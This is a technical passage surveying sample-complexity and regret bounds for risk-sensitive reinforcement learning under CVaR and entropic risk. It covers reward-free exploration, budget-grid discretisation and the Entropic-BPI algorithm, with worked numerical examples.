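A regret-minimizing algorithm learns for one reward function. If its designers later change the penalty for a late delivery or a side effect, it may have too little data on the states that now matter. Jin and colleagues proposed reward-free exploration for the mean return in 2020. The learner first explores without rewards, then must produce a good policy for whatever reward function it receives, without running more episodes.

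*Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Ni, Liu and Lai, 2024) extends reward-free reinforcement learning to static CVaR. With probability at least 1 − δ, the data must be good enough for every reward function at once.

For a fixed policy and budget, an error of x in the expected shortfall changes the CVaR objective by at most x/τ. Such errors enter the bound twice, once for the optimal policy and once for the policy that looks best in the estimated process. Ni and colleagues allow ε/3 for each and the remaining ε/3 for approximate planning. The learner must therefore estimate the expected shortfall to within ετ/3 for every policy, budget and reward function.

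Their algorithm, CVaR-RF-UCRL, tracks an upper bound on that error. For returns between 0 and 1, it is

E_h(s, a) = min{ 1, √(2β(n)/n) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of E_{h+1}(s′, a′) },

with E_{H+1} = 0. Here n is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s at step h, P̂_h is the estimated transition probability and β(n) is a slowly growing threshold. The square root limits the damage from errors in this pair's transition probabilities, given that no shortfall exceeds 1. The sum carries back the errors from later steps. No budget, policy or reward function appears in the formula, which is why one exploration phase serves them all.

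Before each episode, the learner computes E, and in each state it reaches, it takes the action with the largest E. This is ordinary planning with uncertainty in place of reward, and it steers the learner towards reachable parts of the process that it has rarely seen. The learner stops when E at the start state is at most ετ/3.

The risk level affects the algorithm only through this stopping rule. CVaR-RF-UCRL explores as a risk-neutral learner would, but for longer. It can't seek out bad outcomes because it has no rewards to identify them. At τ = 0.05 the factor 1/τ² makes the bound 400 times as large as at τ = 1. As a result, data gathered for one τ are also sufficient for any larger τ at the same accuracy, as Ni and colleagues prove. The rule depends only on the product ετ, so data for τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05 are also sufficient for τ = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, or for τ = 0.025 and ε = 0.1.

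When each reward lies between 0 and 1, their bound on the number of episodes is, up to logarithms,

S²AH⁴ / (τ²ε²).

One factor of S is the usual count of state-action pairs. The other comes from the threshold,

β(n) = log(2SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log( e(1 + n/(S − 1)) ).

A learner that knows the reward function has to estimate the averages of particular value functions over the next state. If the reward function can be anything, an error in any of the S next-state probabilities may matter, so the whole distribution has to be accurate. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10, δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the first part of β is 9.9 and the second is 138. The square root is 0.17, about 200 times the whole-episode target of ετ/3 = 0.0008.

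The extra S is not an artefact of the algorithm, because the lower bound also contains S². Ni and colleagues obtain it by hiding a known hard problem behind a rare event. A new first step leads to a hard reward-free problem for the mean with probability τ, and otherwise to a state that pays the maximum reward at every step. The worst fraction τ of episodes consists of those that enter the hard problem, so the CVaR of any policy is its mean return there. Jin and colleagues had shown that the hard problem takes at least S²AH²/ε² episodes. Only a fraction τ of the new episodes reach it, which gives

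S²AH² / (τε²).

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H²/τ.

Ni and colleagues suggest that a Bernstein inequality might narrow this gap by removing one factor of H, as it did for CVaR-UCBVI. The other factor of H may reflect a weak lower bound, which lacks the factor that step-dependent transitions add to the benchmark for the mean. They expected to improve the dependence on τ only under a continuity assumption. Chen has since removed that assumption from the regret analysis, but the argument concerns a budget chosen for a known reward function, and the paper does not extend it to reward-free learning.

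### Sampling from a simulator

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, treat a whole class of static risk measures at once. They minimise costs, with each step's cost between 0 and 1, and write the risk of a total cost X as

ρ(X) = min over θ in Θ of E[f_θ(X)].

The parameter θ is a d-dimensional vector in a bounded set Θ. For CVaR, θ is a single threshold and f_θ(x) = θ + (x − θ)⁺/τ. If Θ contains one element, the formula is an ordinary expected utility. The simulator returns n next states for each state, action and step, which takes HSAn calls in total. The learner then plans in the process estimated from these samples.

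Their construction adds the cost accumulated so far, x, to the state, and charges each step the amount by which it raises f_θ. A step with cost c is charged

f_θ(x + c) − f_θ(x).

The charges sum to f_θ of the total cost, minus the constant f_θ(0). For CVaR with τ = 0.05 and θ = 3, for example, costs add no charge until the total exceeds 3, and each unit above 3 adds a charge of 20. For a fixed θ, the problem is now the ordinary one of minimizing the expected total charge.

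The size of the charges depends on the Lipschitz constant L_C, the steepest slope of f_θ over all θ and all possible total costs. It is 1 for the mean and 1/τ for CVaR. No charge exceeds L_C, so the variance of the total charge is at most (HL_C)², compared with H² for the mean. The proof follows the risk-neutral one from there and gives

n of order H³L_C²d/ε², and hence H⁴SA L_C²d/ε² calls.

The bound depends on the dimension d because the estimates must hold for every θ simultaneously. With this many calls, the learner estimates the optimal risk to within ε from every start state and can return a policy within 3ε/2 of optimal. When the risk measure is the mean, the bound reduces to the optimal risk-neutral rate.

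This bound contains S and not S² for two reasons. First, the simulator draws separate samples for each step, so the estimated values of later steps are independent of the samples at the current step, and bounding the error of one average is enough. Second, Chávez and Li analyse a slightly randomised policy that shifts gradually from one action to another, because the accumulated cost x is continuous and an optimal policy may switch actions abruptly when x crosses a threshold. The randomised policy's value changes smoothly with x, so checking a fine grid of x values adds only a logarithm. Chávez and Li point out that bounding the error of the whole next-state distribution would avoid the smoothness requirement but add another factor of S.

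Estimating the risk of one fixed policy takes a factor of H fewer calls. If the policy does not depend on the data, errors at different steps partly cancel. But if a policy is chosen because it looks good in the estimated process, its errors may all point the same way.

For CVaR, the bound is H⁴SA/(τ²ε²) calls. The 1/τ² factor comes from using the steepest slope everywhere. A sharper variance bound at the θ the planner picks, similar to Chen's bound for budgets, might remove one factor of 1/τ.

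The slope L_C matters more for other risk measures. For risk-averse entropic risk, it can be as large as e^{|β|H}, so the bound grows like e^{2|β|H}. Essakine and Vernade avoid this squared exponential.

Chávez and Li also consider the worst expected cost over all distributions within divergence D of the true one. The slope can then be infinite, because an adversary may multiply the probability of a rare bad outcome by any amount, whereas CVaR caps the factor at 1/τ. They restrict the parameters to keep the slope finite, which changes the risk by less than the target accuracy. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, their bound is exponential in HD/ε. If D = 0.05 and ε is 5% of the largest possible total cost, the constants in their proof give a factor of e³⁴, about 6 × 10¹⁴. They cite a lower bound for one-step problems to show that such growth is unavoidable in general as ε shrinks, but leave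 open whether the dependence on H can be improved.

### The three guarantees on one scale

Two adjustments make the results for CVaR comparable. Ni and colleagues, as well as Chávez and Li, allow returns of up to about H, so rescaling returns to between 0 and 1 divides their bounds by H². They also allow transition probabilities to change from step to step. CVaR-UCBVI covers this case if it treats each state-step pair as a separate state, which replaces S with SH. The example uses S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and τ = ε = 0.05, again without constants or logarithms.

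| Method | Upper bound | Example | Lower bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret conversion, leading term | SAH/(τε²) episodes | 8 million | SAH/(τε²) | 8 million |
| Reward-free exploration | S²AH²/(τ²ε²) episodes | 32 billion | S²A/(τε²) | 16 million |
| Simulator | SAH²/(τ²ε²) calls | 1.6 billion | larger of SAH²/ε² and SA/(τε²) | 4 million |

A simulator call yields one transition and an episode yields 10, so the 1.6 billion calls correspond to 160 million episodes.

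For regret conversion, the leading term's dependence on τ and H is settled, and only the lower-order terms, which dominate at moderate ε, remain uncertain. Reward-free exploration has the largest gap, a factor of H²/τ, which is 2,000 in the example.

The simulator's lower bound combines two arguments. Telling apart failure probabilities near τ takes about 1/(τε²) calls for each state-action pair. Placing a problem that is hard for the mean after a rare first step, as Ni and colleagues do, gives SAH²/ε² but no factor of 1/τ, because the learner can query the states after that step directly. If the learner instead uses the simulator to play whole episodes, regret conversion takes SAH²/(τε²) calls for a single start state and very small ε, which is a factor of 1/τ fewer than Chávez and Li's bound. In the example that is 80 million calls, still 20 times the lower bound.

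## Discretising the budget: approximation error against computation

CVaR-UCBVI plans with a budget that can take any value between 0 and 1. A computer cannot store a shortfall estimate for every value, so the algorithm uses a finite grid of budgets with spacing η. A coarse grid distorts the returns and can lead to a worse policy, but a finer grid makes planning slower. The spacing barely affects how many episodes the learner needs, because each observed transition can be used for every budget.

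Listing the reachable budgets exactly is impractical. With fixed rewards there are finitely many, but their number can double at every step. If the reward at step h is either 0 or 2^{−h}, one starting budget leads to 1,024 possible budgets after 10 steps and about a billion after 30.

Choosing the starting budget also calls for a grid, although Wang and colleagues don't need one in a problem with a single state and a single step. For a fixed action, b − (1/τ)E[(b − X)⁺] is a concave function of b, so a simple search finds its maximum, and the learner then compares the maxima of the A actions. An accuracy of √(A/(2τK)) is enough for their regret bound, and gradient ascent reaches it in about τK/A steps. In a decision process, the best policy changes with b, and the function to maximise is the upper envelope of many concave functions, which can have several peaks. Take the earlier policies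 A, which always returns 0.5, and B, which returns 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, with τ = 0.5. Their envelope rises to 0.5 at b = 0.5, falls to 0.33 at b = 0.67 and rises to 0.5 again at b = 1. With slightly different rewards, one peak would be higher, and gradient ascent could stop at the lower one.

### Rounding rewards up

Bastani and colleagues introduced the standard remedy, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to CVaR-UCBVI. The planner replaces each reward r with

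φ(r) = min{ 1, η⌈r/η⌉ },

the next multiple of η at or above r, capped at 1. The learner still plays in the true process, but it subtracts φ(r) from its budget instead of r. It therefore acts as it would in an imagined process that has the same transitions and rounded rewards. Comparing the two processes gives the bound:

1. Budgets stay on the grid. If the starting budget is a multiple of η and every rounded reward is too, so is every later budget.
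2. Returns change little. Let the same policy pass through the same states and actions in both processes. Each rounded reward exceeds the true one by less than η, so the rounded return exceeds the true return by at most Hη.
3. CVaR changes little. The shortfall (b − X)⁺ never moves by more than X does. For every b, the expected shortfalls in the two processes differ by at most Hη, and the division by τ turns this into a difference of at most Hη/τ in CVaR.
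4. The benchmark does not fall. The best CVaR in the imagined process is at least the best CVaR in the true one.
5. The loss in episode k is therefore at most the loss in the imagined process plus Hη/τ. Summing over K episodes gives

Reg(K) ≤ Reg_η(K) + KHη/τ,

where Reg_η is the regret in the imagined process, to which the bounds for CVaR-UCBVI apply.

Rounding raises every reward, but step 4 still needs an argument because the rewards are random. With η = 0.1, true rewards of 0.42 and 0.48 both become 0.5. A policy in the true process can take risks after 0.42 and avoid them after 0.48, while a policy in the imagined process receives 0.5 both times. Wang and colleagues let the policy in the imagined process draw a substitute reward from the distribution of true rewards that round to 0.5, and choose its actions as if it had received the substitute. The substitutes have the same distribution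 as the true rewards, so the policy makes the same choices with the same probabilities and collects at least as much reward.

Such a policy remembers random draws that an ordinary history-dependent policy does not have. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy based only on state and budget does as well as any policy that remembers these draws, a step they say Bastani and colleagues had glossed over. With fixed rewards, the state and action already determine the true reward, so no substitute is needed.

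Rounding down would give the same total loss. Policies would do at least as well in the true process as in the imagined one, but the benchmark could fall by as much as the policies lose under rounding up. Rounding up has the advantage that an optimistic estimate in the imagined process is also optimistic for the true process. Wang and colleagues use this property to extend their sharpest regret bound to the grid.

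### The bound without a density

In that extension, rounded returns take finitely many values, so they cannot have a density. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the true returns, rather than the rounded ones, have a density of at least p_min. Their regret bound then has an additional term of order √(SAHKη/p_min)/τ, which grows like K^{1/4} when η = 1/√K.

Chen removes both the assumption and the extra term. The regret in the true process is at most the bound for exact budgets, whose leading term is √(SAK/τ), plus KHη/τ. Most of the earlier proof carries over, including the argument from budget 0 (since 0 is a grid point), but two details need attention.

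First, the regret bound assumes returns of at most 1, but rounding can raise them to as much as 1 + Hη. Chen keeps the starting budget between 0 and 1. Because rewards are nonnegative, every shortfall then also lies between 0 and 1, which is enough for the proof.

Second, the learner searches only the grid for its starting budget, which adds no error in the imagined process if η = 1/m for a whole number m. For a fixed policy in that process, b − (1/τ)E[(b − X)⁺] is piecewise linear in b, with breakpoints at possible values of the return. All breakpoints up to 1 are grid points, as are 0 and 1. A piecewise linear function on [0, 1] reaches its maximum at a breakpoint or an endpoint, so some grid point is optimal for each policy and hence for the best policy.

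### Removing the factor 1/τ

The bound Hη/τ is valid but larger than necessary. Step 3 compares the two CVaR formulas at the same b, although each may use its own. Suppose that b is the best choice for the rounded return. For the true return, use b − Hη. The first term of the formula falls by Hη. The true return is at most Hη below the rounded one, so its shortfall below b − Hη is no larger than the rounded return's shortfall below b. The true CVaR is therefore at most Hη lower, whatever τ is, and

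Reg(K) ≤ Reg_η(K) + KHη.

Bastani and colleagues had in effect proved this already. They round the rewards of one step at a time, passing through H intermediate processes, and show that each change lowers every quantile of the return by at most η. An average of quantiles, such as CVaR, therefore also falls by at most η per step. Their theorem states a total loss of η, but their proof gives Hη, which agrees with their remark that a target error of ε requires a spacing of ε/H.

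The same shift argument applies to every OCE, because adding a constant to a return adds that constant to its OCE, and a higher return never has a lower OCE. For risk-averse entropic risk, this argument avoids a factor of e^{|β|H}.

Even Hη is a worst case, because only rewards that are not multiples of η add to the error. If all rewards are multiples of 0.01, a grid with that spacing is exact. If each episode gives a single reward at its end, the loss is at most η.

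### Running time and the choice of η

For each episode, the planner fills a table with one entry per step, state, action and budget, which is SAH/η entries. Each entry averages over S next states and up to 1/η rounded rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore give a total time of order

S²AHK/η²,

with either bonus. The search for the starting budget adds only 1/η operations per episode.

They recommend η = 1/√K, which makes the running time S²AHK². They describe the added regret as lower order, but under their own bound the added term KHη/τ becomes H√K/τ, which grows with K as fast as the regret itself and is H/√(SAτ) times √(SAK/τ). Their appendix instead uses η = 1/K, which reduces the added regret to H/τ but makes the running time grow like K³.

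To keep KHη/τ at or below √(SAK/τ), η must be at most √(SAτ/K)/H. Substituting this into the running time gives

S²AHK · H²K/(SAτ) = SH³K²/τ.

With the sharper bound KHη, a spacing of √(SA/(τK))/H is enough, which reduces the time by a factor of 1/τ², to SH³K²τ. The table compares the choices for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, τ = 0.05 and a million episodes, for which the leading term of the regret is about 28,000. The operation counts omit constants.

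| Spacing η | Grid intervals | Operations | Added regret, KHη/τ | Added regret, KHη |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(SA/(τK))/H = 0.0028 | 354 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 566,000 | 28,000 |
| 1/√K = 0.001 | 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| √(SAτ/K)/H = 0.00014 | 7,071 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 28,000 | 1,400 |
| 1/K = 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 4 × 10²¹ | 200 | 10 |

Under the sharper bound, the recommended spacing adds a term about a third the size of the leading term in this example. The ratio of the two is H√(τ/(SA)), which does not shrink as K grows and exceeds 1 for episodes longer than 28 steps.

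Two changes greatly reduce the computation. If rewards are fixed, each entry needs only one rounded reward, and the time falls to S²AHK/η. For η = 0.001 this is 4 × 10¹² operations instead of 4 × 10¹⁵. Wang and colleagues also mention that the planner can wait until enough new observations have arrived, as earlier algorithms for the mean return do, instead of running before every episode. A common rule is to plan again only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. With 40 pairs and 10 million visits in total, that happens fewer than 1,000 times, which reduces the 4 × 10¹² operations to about 4 × 10⁹. Delayed planning changes the regret bound, typically by a constant factor.

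Without delayed planning, computation time grows faster than the number of episodes K because the grid must become finer as K grows. Wang and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable even in Lipschitz bandits, where the learner chooses from a continuum of actions whose mean rewards vary smoothly.

### A fixed grid for identification

A learner that has to return one ε-optimal policy can use the same grid throughout. If it allows half of its error for rounding, a spacing of η = τε/(2H) is sufficient under the bound Hη/τ. For H = 20 and τ = ε = 0.05, this is 0.0000625, or 16,000 grid points. With the sharper bound, η = ε/(2H) is sufficient, which reduces the grid to 800 points. One planning pass is then 400 times as fast with random rewards and 20 times as fast with fixed rewards.

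In the reward-free method of Ni and colleagues, the grid-based planner CVaR-VI-DISC may have an error of up to ε/3. For that error, the same two bounds give 24,000 and 1,200 grid points in this example.

### The two-step example on a coarse grid

The earlier two-step episode with τ = 0.6 shows how rounding can affect a policy. In that episode, the best policy takes the gamble for 0.5 after a first reward of 0 and the safe 0.25 after a first reward of 0.5, and has a CVaR of 0.458.

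With η = 0.5, the safe reward of 0.25 becomes 0.5, while the other rewards stay the same. The safe action now gives the same reward as a winning gamble, so the planner chooses it after either first reward. This policy has a CVaR of 0.583 in the imagined process but 0.333 in the true process. The loss of 0.125 is far below both bounds, Hη/τ = 1.67 and Hη = 1.

The grid is exact with η = 0.25 but not with η = 1/3 or η = 1/5, yet the planner finds the best policy in all three cases. When there are finitely many policies, the loss falls to exactly zero once the rounding error is too small to change their order. Here the second-best policy has a CVaR of 0.417, a gap of 0.042 from the best. The sharper bound guarantees the right choice only with about 50 grid points, and the looser one only with about 80, although three intervals are enough.

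### Grids over budgets and over costs

Instead of rounding rewards, a planner can keep them exact and restrict the budget to a net, a set of values at most a distance ς apart. Wang, Lyu and colleagues do this for offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot collect more. For any OCE whose utility has slope at most L_u, and with fixed rewards, they show that the net adds

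(1 + L_u)ς

to the loss of the returned policy. Moving the starting budget by ς changes the first term of the OCE formula by ς and the expected utility by at most L_uς.

For CVaR, L_u is 1/τ. With returns between 0 and 1, τ = ε = 0.05 and half of the error allowed for the net, ς is about 0.0012, which gives 840 points. There is no factor of H because the error from the net enters the bound only once. If rewards are multiples of ς, a budget that starts on the net stays on it and needs no rounding. Otherwise the remaining budget b − r can fall between two points, and a planner that rounds it at every step may add an error of L_uς each time.

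The error from discretising the starting budget alone does not need the factor L_u. Moving down to the next net point reduces the first term by at most ς, and a lower budget never reduces the best expected utility. Dropping L_u makes a large difference for utilities with steep slopes, such as that of risk-averse entropic risk.

The net over accumulated costs in the simulator proof of Chávez and Li can be far finer than a planner's grid, because the number of simulator calls depends on the net's size only through its logarithm. For 20 steps, 5 actions, τ = 0.05 and an accuracy of 5% of the largest total cost, the constants in their proof give a net of roughly 2 × 10¹¹ points, and the logarithm of that number is only about 26. No planner could work with a table that large, so computing the policy requires a separate, much coarser grid.

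### Why a grid over risk levels can fail

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a different extra state variable, the risk level itself. The idea comes from describing CVaR as a reweighting of probabilities. Of the episodes that pass through a given next state, some share are among the worst fraction τ of all episodes, and that share becomes the risk level there. A planner can then work backwards over pairs of state and risk level. Since the risk level lies between 0 and 1, its grid does not depend on the rewards.

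Chávez and Li note that these equations hold only for evaluating a given policy, not for finding the best one. Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that planning this way can remain suboptimal no matter how fine the grid is. For example, suppose τ = 0.5 and an episode moves with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 or to a state where the learner chooses one of three actions.

| Action | Reward | CVaR of the whole episode |
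|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bold | 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.5 with probability 0.75, otherwise 0 | 0.375 |

The worst half of all episodes contains a fraction y of those that reach the choice and a fraction 1 − y of the others. For a fixed action, the CVaR of the whole episode is the minimum over y of

y · CVaR_y(action) + 0.5(1 − y).

The last column of the table lists this minimum. It occurs at y = 1 for the safe action, at y = 0.3 for the bold one and at any y from 0.25 upwards for the middle one.

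A planner over risk levels reverses the order. It first picks the action with the highest CVaR at each level y, which is the safe action for y below 0.4 and the bold one above. At y = 0.4 both have a CVaR of 0.25, and the middle action has 0.1875. The planner then minimises over y, which gives 0.4 at y = 0.4. No policy attains this value, and the chosen action, safe or bold, has a true CVaR of 0.25 or 0.35. The middle action is not the best at any level, so a finer grid cannot recover it.

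The error comes from exchanging a maximum over actions with a minimum over y, which can raise the result. With a budget, both operations are maximisations, so their order does not matter. At a starting budget of 0.5, the expected shortfall after the choice is 0.25 for the safe action, 0.15 for the bold one and 0.125 for the middle one. The planner takes the middle action and computes 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.125)/0.5 = 0.375, the best attainable CVaR.

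## Learning from episodes under entropic risk

A learner with an entropic criterion can plan on the original states, without a budget. Let Q_h(s, a) be the best entropic value of the rewards from step h onwards after taking action a in state s, and V_h(s) the value of the best action there. Then

exp(βQ_h(s, a)) = exp(βr_h(s, a)) · E[exp(βV_{h+1}(s′))],

with V_{H+1} = 0. This exponential Bellman equation is the undiscounted entropic recursion with the logarithm removed. Written in terms of Z = exp(βV), it is linear: the learner averages Z over the next states and multiplies by exp(βr). The best action has the largest Z if β is positive and the smallest if β is negative, because exp(βV) then falls as V rises.

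Rewards already collected multiply the Z of every action by the same positive number, so they don't change which action is best. In the two-step episode from the CVaR section, the first reward is 0 or 0.5, and the learner then chooses between a certain 0.25 and a gamble that pays 0.5 with probability 0.8. At β = −2 the gamble is better because it has the lower Z, 0.494 against 0.607. After a first reward of 0.5, both values are multiplied by e^{−1}, giving 0.182 and 0.223, and the gamble is still better. For |β| above 4 log 4, or about 5.5, the safe action is better regardless of the first reward.

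Liang and Luo trace this to what economists call the independence property. If one return distribution has a higher entropic value than another, mixing both in the same proportion with any third distribution preserves the order, so the later part of an optimal policy is optimal for the remaining steps. CVaR lacks this property. At τ = 0.6, after a first reward of 0.5, the gamble on its own has a CVaR of 0.833 and the safe action 0.75. When each is mixed with the runs that start with a 0, where the learner gambles, the gamble has the lower CVaR, 0.417 against 0.458 for the safe action.

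### From exp(|β|H²) to exp(|β|H)

In 2020, Fei and colleagues gave the first two algorithms with regret guarantees for this criterion. Risk-Sensitive Value Iteration (RSVI) works backwards through the steps before each episode. For every pair of state and action it has visited, it averages exp(β(r + V_{h+1}(s′))) over the next states it observed, corrects the average with a bonus and takes the logarithm. If β is negative, RSVI subtracts the bonus, because a smaller exponential means a higher value. Risk-Sensitive Q-learning (RSQ) keeps a running average for each pair and updates only the pair it has just visited. Up to logarithms, the regret bounds are

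((e^{3|β|H²} − 1)/|β|) √(S²AK) for RSVI and ((e^{3|β|H²} − 1)/|β|) √(SAHK) for RSQ.

When |β| = 1 and H = 10, the exponential is e^{300}. The bounds are moderate only when |β| is of order 1/H², and the criterion is then barely sensitive to risk.

*Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) identified the source of the H² in the exponent. The earlier proof follows the error in V from step to step. At each step, for positive β (negative β is similar), it converts an error in V_{h+1} into an error in exp(βV_{h+1}), which can enlarge it by a factor of e^{βH}, and then converts back with the logarithm, which in the worst case does not shrink it. The two worst cases do not occur together, but the proof allows for both at each of the H steps, so the factors multiply to e^{βH²}.

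The new proof follows the error in Z instead. By the exponential Bellman equation,

(error in Z at step h) ≤ e^{βr_h} · (error in Z at step h + 1) + bonus + noise.

The factors now multiply to the exponential of β times the total reward collected so far, which is at most e^{β(h−1)} at step h. Converting Z to V once, at the start state, completes the argument.

This recursion needs a different bonus. RSVI multiplies 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, by e^{βH} − 1 at every step. With weights of up to e^{β(h−1)} on these bonuses, their total could reach e^{2βH}. But only H − h + 1 rewards remain at step h, so Z lies between 1 and e^{β(H−h+1)}, and a multiplier of e^{β(H−h+1)} − 1 is enough. At β = 1 and H = 10, it falls from 22,025 at the first step to 1.7 at the last. After weighting, the last step contributes at most about 14,000, compared with 180 million under the old bonus. Fei and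 colleagues call the new bonus "doubly decaying" because it shrinks both with the number of visits and along the episode.

The revised algorithms, RSVI2 and RSQ2, have regret bounds proportional to e^{|β|H}. For RSQ2, the table below uses a later restatement of the bound, which is H times the bound in the original theorem. The restatement matches the known bound for ordinary Q-learning as β goes to 0.

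Liang and Luo reach the same rate as RSVI2 by learning the whole distribution of the return for each state and action and applying optimism to that distribution. The two approaches are closely related because, as Fei and colleagues point out, solving the exponential Bellman equation for every value of β gives the moment generating function of the return, which determines its distribution. For a single β, though, the learner needs only one number per state.

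Storing the full distribution can take a lot of memory, because the number of possible returns can grow by a factor of S with each step backwards. Liang and Luo's model-free version uses memory of order S^H, or about 10¹³ entries for 20 states and 10 steps. Their model-based version uses only HS²A, and a third version replaces the distributions with a compact representation. All three have the same regret bound.

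### Bounds that depend on the problem

The last conversion, from Z to V, still loses a great deal. It uses the inequality

V* − V^π ≤ (Z* − Z^π)/β,

which for positive β is tight only when Z is close to 1. Suppose that β = 1, Z* = 20,000 and Z^π = 10,000. The true difference in value is log 2, or 0.69, but the inequality gives 10,000.

Hu and Leung (2023), in *A Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bound for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, divide by the size of Z instead:

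log Z* − log Z^π ≤ (Z* − Z^π)/Z^π.

This gives 1 in the example. The relative error in Z then matters, so the bound depends on the coefficient of variation of the next state's Z, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. This coefficient is at most of order e^{|β|(H−h)/2}, whose exponent is half that of the range of Z, and it can be much smaller. A next-state Z with mean 10,000 and standard deviation 100 is easier to learn than one with mean 2 and standard deviation 10, although its variance is 100 times as large.

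The algorithm adapts UCB-Advantage, a method for maximizing the mean return. It first learns a rough reference value for each state and later estimates only the difference from it, which varies less than the value itself. It also updates its estimates only at the end of stages, each about 1 + 1/H times as long as the last.

The resulting bound is smaller than that of RSQ2 by a factor of √H in every decision process. It matches the lower bound of order e^{|β|(H−1)/2}√(SAT)/|β|, where T = KH, up to logarithmic factors in a class of processes with a favourable structure. The algorithm need not know that the process belongs to this class. Hu and Leung also prove a lower bound proportional to the largest coefficient of variation under the optimal policy, so the dependence on this quantity is unavoidable. For a general process, however, their guarantee still contains e^{|β|H}.

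If every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least some minimum gap, regret can grow like log K instead of √K. *Cascaded Gaps* (2022) proves bounds of this kind for two model-free algorithms. In suitable settings, these bounds improve exponentially on bounds that don't depend on the gaps.

The table compares the guarantees that hold for every process. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the leading term falls below KH, the largest possible regret, for S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and |β| = 1, ignoring logarithms and constants.

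| Algorithm | Leading term of the regret | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| RSVI | (e^{3\|β\|H²} − 1) √(S²AK) / \|β\| | 10²⁶² |
| RSQ | (e^{3\|β\|H²} − 1) √(SAHK) / \|β\| | 10²⁶² |
| RSVI2, and Liang and Luo | (e^{\|β\|H} − 1) √(S²AH²K) / \|β\| | 970 billion |
| RSQ2 | (e^{\|β\|H} − 1) √(SAH³K) / \|β\| | 485 billion |
| Hu and Leung | (e^{\|β\|H} − 1) √(SAH²K) / \|β\| | 49 billion |

### Identification with Entropic-BPI

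Converting the best general regret bounds into an identification guarantee squares their factor e^{|β|H}. At |β|H = 10, the squared factor is about 485 million, while the factor in the lower bound is about 22,000. Before Essakine and Vernade's work, this conversion was the only way to get an identification guarantee in the online model. Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI (for best-policy identification), closes the gap using the ideas already introduced. It stays in exponential form, bases its bonus on a variance and measures errors relative to the size of Z.

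Take β positive first. The algorithm knows the rewards and estimates the transitions. Write P̂Z for the average of Z over next states under the estimated probabilities, and n for the number of visits to a state-action pair at step h. Before each episode, Entropic-BPI does the following:

1. It works backwards from Z⁺ = Z⁻ = 1 after the last step and computes an upper and a lower estimate of the optimal Z for every state and action:

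   Z⁺_h(s, a) = e^{βr} [ P̂Z⁺_{h+1} + b + (1/H) P̂(Z⁺_{h+1} − Z⁻_{h+1}) ],

   Z⁻_h(s, a) = e^{βr} [ P̂Z⁻_{h+1} − b − (1/H) P̂(Z⁺_{h+1} − Z⁻_{h+1}) ].

It cuts both off at the smallest and largest possible values, and for each state it keeps the maximum over actions. It then plans the policy π that takes the action with the largest Z⁺ in each state, and computes a certificate D, an upper bound on how far π may fall short in Z. If D is small enough relative to Z⁺ at the start state, it stops and returns π. Otherwise it plays one episode with π and updates the counts.

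The bonus b has two parts:

b = √(8 · Var · L/n) + (a term of order (S + H) e^{β(H−h)} L/n).

Here L is a logarithmic factor and Var is the variance of Z⁺_{h+1} under the estimated transitions. Suppose that β = 1 and that an action gives a total further reward of 10 with probability 1/22,027 and 0 otherwise. Then Z at the next state is 22,026 or 1, with a range of about 22,000 and a standard deviation of about 148. A bonus based on the range, as in RSVI2, is therefore about e^{10/2} ≈ 148 times as large as one based on the standard deviation.

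The second part of the bonus still contains the full range, but it shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The 1/H terms in the estimates compensate for using the variance of Z⁺ in place of the unknown variance of the optimal Z. They enlarge errors by a factor of about 1 + 1/H per step, which compounds to less than e over the episode.

The difference Z⁺ − Z⁻ would not serve as a certificate. Z⁻ is a lower estimate for the optimal policy, and π may be worse than that. The certificate instead follows π itself:

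D_h(s, a) = e^{βr} [ 3b + (1 + 3/H) P̂D_{h+1} ],

with D_{H+1} = 0, the actions of π at later steps and the same cut-off as before. The proof constructs an auxiliary sequence that lies below both Z⁻ and the true Z of π, and shows that Z⁺ exceeds this sequence by at most D. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, Z* − Z^π ≤ D at the start state after every episode.

### A stopping rule stated as a ratio

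The loss of the policy is

V* − V^π = (1/β) log(Z*/Z^π) ≤ (1/β) log(1 + D/Z^π).

This is at most ε if D ≤ (e^{βε} − 1) Z^π. The learner does not know Z^π, but it knows that Z^π is at least Z⁺ − D. Substituting this lower bound and solving for D gives the rule

D/Z⁺ ≤ 1 − e^{−βε}.

For small βε, the right-hand side is about βε. Suppose β = 1, ε = 0.1 and Z⁺ = 20,000, so the policy's value is close to 10. The rule lets the learner stop once D is below about 1,900. A rule based on the inequality V* − V^π ≤ (Z* − Z^π)/β would require D ≤ 0.1, which is about 19,000 times as strict. Since errors shrink like 1/√n, meeting it would take about 360 million times as many observations.

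When β is negative, a lower Z is better, so Z⁻ becomes the optimistic estimate and the planner chooses the action with the smallest Z⁻. The rule becomes D/Z⁻ ≤ 1 − e^{−|β|ε}. All values of Z lie between e^{−|β|H} and 1, and the difficulty comes from how small they can be. At β = −1, a policy that always collects a total reward of 10 has Z = 0.000045, so for ε = 0.1 the certificate has to fall to about 0.000004.

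### The relative variance of exp(βR)

The number of episodes depends on how fast D/Z^π falls. In the benchmark for the mean, the variances at individual steps add up to the variance of the return. The same is true here for exponentials. If each step's variance of Z carries the weight exp(2β × rewards so far), the sum over the episode is exactly the variance of exp(βR). The identity relies on the linearity of the exponential Bellman equation and has no counterpart for V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and up to constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, it gives

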